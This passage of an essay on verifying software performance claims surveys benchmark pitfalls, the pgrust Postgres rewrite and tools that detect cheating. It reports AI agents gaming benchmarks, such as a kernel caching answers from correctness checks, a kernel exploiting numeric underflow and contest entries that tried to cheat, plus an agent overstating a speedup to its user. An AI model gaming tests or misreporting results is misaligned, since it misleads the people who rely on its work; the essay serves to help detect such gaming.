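A reader should also check what the new program was compared with. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust with the help of an AI model. A commenter in a forum thread of the same title put the speedup at 2% to 5% and the bill at about $165,000. *Did AI Rewrite PostgreSQL in Rust?* (Feng, 2026) reports that Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley, attributes the speedup to a compiler setting that optimizes the whole program at once, which Zig already supported. If Kelley is right, Bun could have had the same speedup without changing languages, though speed wasn't the only reason for the rewrite.

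Some announcements leave out too many details for anyone to check them. According to *Benchmarks and Obscurantism* (melvyn, 2026), the data company Databricks showed a rival database, ClickHouse, crashing in a benchmark during a keynote, but didn't disclose the hardware or settings. ClickHouse's team tried to reproduce the crash with the one test it could identify, and a single machine handled about 420 queries a second. ClickHouse published this account, so it's hardly neutral, but readers can easily verify its complaint about the missing details.

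### Checks that require running the program

A computer can compare the benchmark's files with the originals in seconds, and this check would have exposed FRE's changed interface. But a program can break the rules without changing those files, and the comparison won't detect that. For example, ClickBench's rules require entrants to disable any cache of query results. In a public complaint, *QuestDB Benchmark Compliance Issue*, xe-nvdk alleged that the entry for the database QuestDB broke this rule because its scripts never switched off caches that are on by default.

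The original harness may also have a flaw. *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*, by an AI agent called Twinkle, describes the agent's entry in a contest for the fastest eigendecomposition, a standard matrix calculation, on an Nvidia chip. The entry took first place with a time of 1.2 milliseconds, about a sixth of the runner-up's. Like some of the kernels in Nvidia's tests, it stored its answers during the correctness check and looked them up in the timed runs, which used the same matrices. Twinkle's fastest legitimate version took 29.9 milliseconds.

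Every answer was correct and nobody had changed the harness. But on a new matrix, the program would have had to do the calculation, and the extra time would have shown that the speedup was fake. Anyone who tests a program on new inputs should therefore time those runs as well as check the answers.

Zhang and colleagues checked GPU kernels on hidden inputs but timed them only on the original ones, which let a dubious kernel through. The task was to keep a running product along rows of 32,768 numbers, all between 0 and 1. After about 150 numbers, the product becomes too small for the computer to store and turns into zero. GPT-5.5's kernel stopped there and left the rest of the row at zero, which made it 4.3 times as fast as PyTorch. The result is correct for ordinary numbers, because zero times any such number is zero. But with numbers close to 1, the product would take much longer to reach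 zero, and most of the speedup would probably disappear.

Random inputs can also hide wrong answers. Another task was to compare a table of predictions with a list of targets, one for each column, and return the average error. Kimi K2.6's kernel used one target for each row instead. Across a billion random entries, the two averages were almost the same, so the mistake passed every hidden test. Inputs with a pattern, such as columns that differ systematically, would have been more likely to expose it.

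Two other tests are easy to run. *KernelGenBench* (2026) runs a program, replaces its supposedly fast part with code that does nothing, and runs it again. If the output is the same, the fast part wasn't contributing. The other test is to run the program twice on the same input and compare the answers. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel that had a claimed 104-fold speedup but was reading garbage from memory. The startup caught it only after adding a check of this kind.

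Small gains also require repeated runs. Musings on computer systems' *Performance engineering requires stable benchmarks* (2020) defines noise as outside influences on a measurement, such as other programs on the same processor. If single runs have a standard deviation of s, and someone runs both versions n times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

s × √(2/n)

If benchmark results have a standard deviation of 3% and each version is run three times, the standard error of the difference is about 2.4%, so a 2% gain can't be distinguished from noise. Running each version eighteen times would reduce the standard error to 1%. A 40% gain needs far fewer runs, but repetition can't expose a mistake that affects every run in the same way.

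Trying a different workload takes more effort, because someone has to decide what a realistic one looks like. Pechkurov, who works on QuestDB, showed how much a small choice can matter. ClickBench runs each query three times and uses the faster of the last two runs, but its scripts restart some databases before every run. Pechkurov kept them open, as an analyst would, and left the queries and data alone. Lower scores are better:

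| Database | Restarted for each run | Kept open |
|---|---|---|
| DuckDB | 1.353 | 1.194 |
| Polars | 1.361 | 1.485 |
| DataFusion | 1.955 | 2.084 |
| ClickHouse | 2.082 | 1.925 |
| Hyper | 3.609 | 1.803 |

Hyper became 2.17 times as fast and rose from last place to third. Polars ran as before, because ClickBench already kept it open. Its score still got worse, since scores are relative to the fastest database on each query. Nobody had cheated in either version of the test.

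The last check is to use the program for real work, for example by sending it half of a service's requests. This catches nearly every problem that matters to the person running it, but it can take weeks and means trusting new software with real data. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) offers an easier compromise for GPU code. It tests each kernel inside a complete AI framework and runs the timing and accuracy checks in separate processes that the kernel can't reach.

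### A worked case: pgrust

Postgres is a widely used database written in C. In 2026, Michael Malis, who had managed very large Postgres installations, used coding agents to produce a Rust version called pgrust. In July he announced that it passed 46,066 queries from Postgres's test suite. He also claimed that an unreleased version was 50% faster on TPC-C, a benchmark of business transactions, and about 300 times faster on analytical queries, which summarize large amounts of data.

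Ruohang Feng, whose product Pigsty is built around Postgres, examined these claims. He had Claude compare 18 of pgrust's test files with the official ones, and they matched byte for byte, so he concluded that the test result was genuine. The speed claims were harder to check because the code, settings and hardware weren't public at the time. One Postgres developer asked whether a setting called fsync had been on. It makes the database wait until data is on disk, so switching it off can make transactions much faster. The script for the correctness tests switches it off, which is normal for such tests, but a speed comparison would be unfair if fsync were off for pgrust and on for Postgres.

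Version 0.2 followed later that summer. pgrust's *Rebuilding Postgres for 300x faster analytics* claims that pgrust is 30% faster than Postgres on transaction benchmarks, and that on ClickBench it is 300 times faster than Postgres and also faster than ClickHouse.

A 300-fold speedup is plausible for pgrust, a Rust translation of Postgres, because its new version stores each column of a table separately. Postgres stores each row together, so a query that adds up one column of ClickBench's 105-column table has to read past the other 104. A database that stores columns separately can read just the one it needs, or about 1% of the data if the columns are equally wide. ClickHouse also stores columns separately, and according to Feng it was already 100 to 1,000 times faster than Postgres on ClickBench. Feng argues that pgrust's gain comes from the different design and is not evidence that Rust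 is 300 times faster than C.

The announcement attributes about a factor of ten to a new query engine and demonstrates it with a toy program that adds up 500 million numbers. A miniature version of Postgres's engine takes 1.3 seconds, and the optimized version takes 0.135 seconds. The numbers occupy 4 gigabytes, so the fast version reads about 30 gigabytes a second, which is plausible for a modern server. One of the optimizations is code written for this single query, which the post calls cheating. pgrust's solution is to generate such code automatically for whatever query arrives, which makes the technique general rather than specific to one benchmark.

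In Pechkurov's results, keeping a database open changed its speed by a factor of 2.17 at most. A difference of that size could easily reverse pgrust's lead over ClickHouse, but it can't explain a factor of 300. The 30% lead on transactions most needs checking, since an ordinary difference in settings could produce it. A reader would also need to run their own queries to find out whether pgrust's developers had tuned it to the 43 public ones.

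### Whom to trust

Checking one claim this way can take hours, while an agent can produce another in seconds. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues report in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat* that the contest platform KernelBot received 182,798 entries in 32 days. Spending five minutes on each would take about 60 people working eight hours a day for all 32 days.

Luu used to look at most of the claims he came across in some detail, but he no longer has time, so he presumes they are false. He makes an exception for pgrust because he trusts Malis not to do anything shady with benchmarks, though he hasn't looked into its optimizations. If he hadn't known Malis was involved, he would have taken pgrust for another low-quality AI rewrite.

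That admission shows a drawback of the rule. A stranger who had done the same work would have been ignored, and if everyone followed the rule, an honest newcomer would find it hard to earn a reputation. Luu accepts that he will sometimes be wrong and doesn't know what else to do.

An author's reputation is also weaker evidence when agents do the work. Luu is honest and experienced, yet his agent reported to him that FRE was 40% faster than the Rust crate. Reputation helps only if the author has checked the agent's work, so an author's testing methods are a better reason for trust than good intentions.

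Newcomers can make a claim easier to believe by publishing a prediction before they have the results. Richard Jelinek does this in a post about pperl, a version of Perl written in Rust. On one regex benchmark, the JavaScript runtime Node needs a seventh as many instructions as pperl. Jelinek is building a regex compiler and predicts that its first stage will cut pperl's instruction count by a factor of three to five. He published the prediction so that readers could check it against the release.

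Jelinek's rule is to fix every weakness in a general way or not at all. He chose his first target by studying the benchmark, where four patterns take up about 55% of the work. But the first stage will also support capturing groups, which extract parts of a match. The benchmark never uses them, but Jelinek found them common in his collection of 1,844 test files. Work that can't raise the score is a good sign that the author cares about other uses. In test mode, pperl will also repeat every match with the old engine and compare the full results.

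### Can AI do the checking?

Luu has tried using language models to analyze performance claims. Their verdicts correlate with what he would conclude but are "often quite wrong". He gives no error rate, but researchers have measured how well models detect cheating in code.

Models are best at spotting cheats on small, clear problems. Gabor and colleagues found that GPT-5 made one false accusation and missed no known cheats on unambiguous contest problems, though they expected larger programs to be harder. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which covers machine learning tasks, two models agreed on 93.6% of runs. On 25 cases with clear human verdicts, most of them chosen for their difficulty, each model matched the human only 19 times. Even when the two models agreed on these cases, they were wrong in 5 out of 23.

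The two models that reviewed Zhang and colleagues' 453 fast kernels disagreed much more. GPT-5.5 flagged 40 kernels and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14, but only six were on both lists. Two of those six turned out to be legitimate tuning for a known table size. Trusting only joint verdicts would also have missed the eight kernels that only Claude flagged, which contained incorrect algebra that happened to give nearly correct answers in the tests.

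A correct flag can also come with a wrong explanation. Claude wrongly objected that the running-product kernel would give incorrect answers for numbers of 1 or more. The kernel stops only when the product is exactly zero, so with such numbers it would keep multiplying. Passing this objection on to the author would be making a false accusation.

How useful a verdict is depends on how common fakes are. Suppose a model catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of honest work. For 1,000 claims, the results would be:

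| Fakes among the 1,000 | Share of flagged claims that are honest | Share of passed claims that are fake |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 61% | 0.4% |
| 800 | 1.4% | 30% |

The first row is close to the 3.45% rate of hacked entries that Baslak and colleagues initially found. In such a contest, a person should review a flagged entry before anyone disqualifies it. The second row is closer to Luu's impression of launch posts. A flag on one of those posts would be a good reason to stop reading, but a clean verdict would be only weak evidence that the speedup is real.

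According to *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, the detector for the benchmark GSO takes a majority vote of GPT-5's verdicts. Asking the same model several times helps only with random mistakes, because the model may make the same mistake about a piece of code every time.

Models are more useful when people can easily check their output, as with Feng's comparison of test files. An agent could also look for an input that makes a fast program give a wrong answer or suddenly slow down. Anyone could then run that input to confirm the problem, much as a working exploit confirms a security flaw. Checking early also helps, because once an agent has gamed one attempt, its later attempts tend to inherit the trick, according to *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026).

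### What maintainers have changed

KernelBot's organizers added KernelGuard, which combines fixed rules, a check for physically impossible speeds and a language model that looks for cheating. When the model flags a new trick with high confidence, the system turns the finding into a rule that takes little compute and that people can inspect. In three contests, the share of hacked entries fell from 3.45% to 0.37%. Some of that drop may come from cheats that KernelGuard misses, but honest competitors still face fewer of the known ones.

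ClickBench's maintainers have mostly automated running the entries, which makes published results easier to repeat. The changelog of ClickBench (2025) also records that they corrected a database's reported data size, which was 1,000 times too small. Since November 2025 they have distinguished runs that start with empty caches from runs that don't. ClickHouse, which maintains the benchmark, also competes in it. In July 2025, it cut its database's loading time from 120 seconds to 9 by choosing a better file format, after noticing that competitors had taken more care over this.

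SPEC's rules for its 2026 processor suite partly answer McCalpin's old question about when an optimization is a "benchmark special". SPEC counts an optimization as special if, for example, it recognizes a benchmark by name or depends on information that could only have come from the benchmark. A company can defend an optimization by showing that it speeds up an independently written, real-world program, or part of one, by more than 1.75%. The company has to compare the median of ten runs with the optimization on to the median of ten runs with it off.

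This is much clearer than asking whether an optimization is widely applicable, but the threshold is low. An optimization that makes a benchmark program 12 times as fast and one outside program 2% faster would pass, unless it also met one of the criteria for a special. If it did, SPEC would turn to more subjective criteria. SPEC also has no independent auditor, assumes that whoever runs the tests is honest, and lets companies publish their results without submitting them for review.
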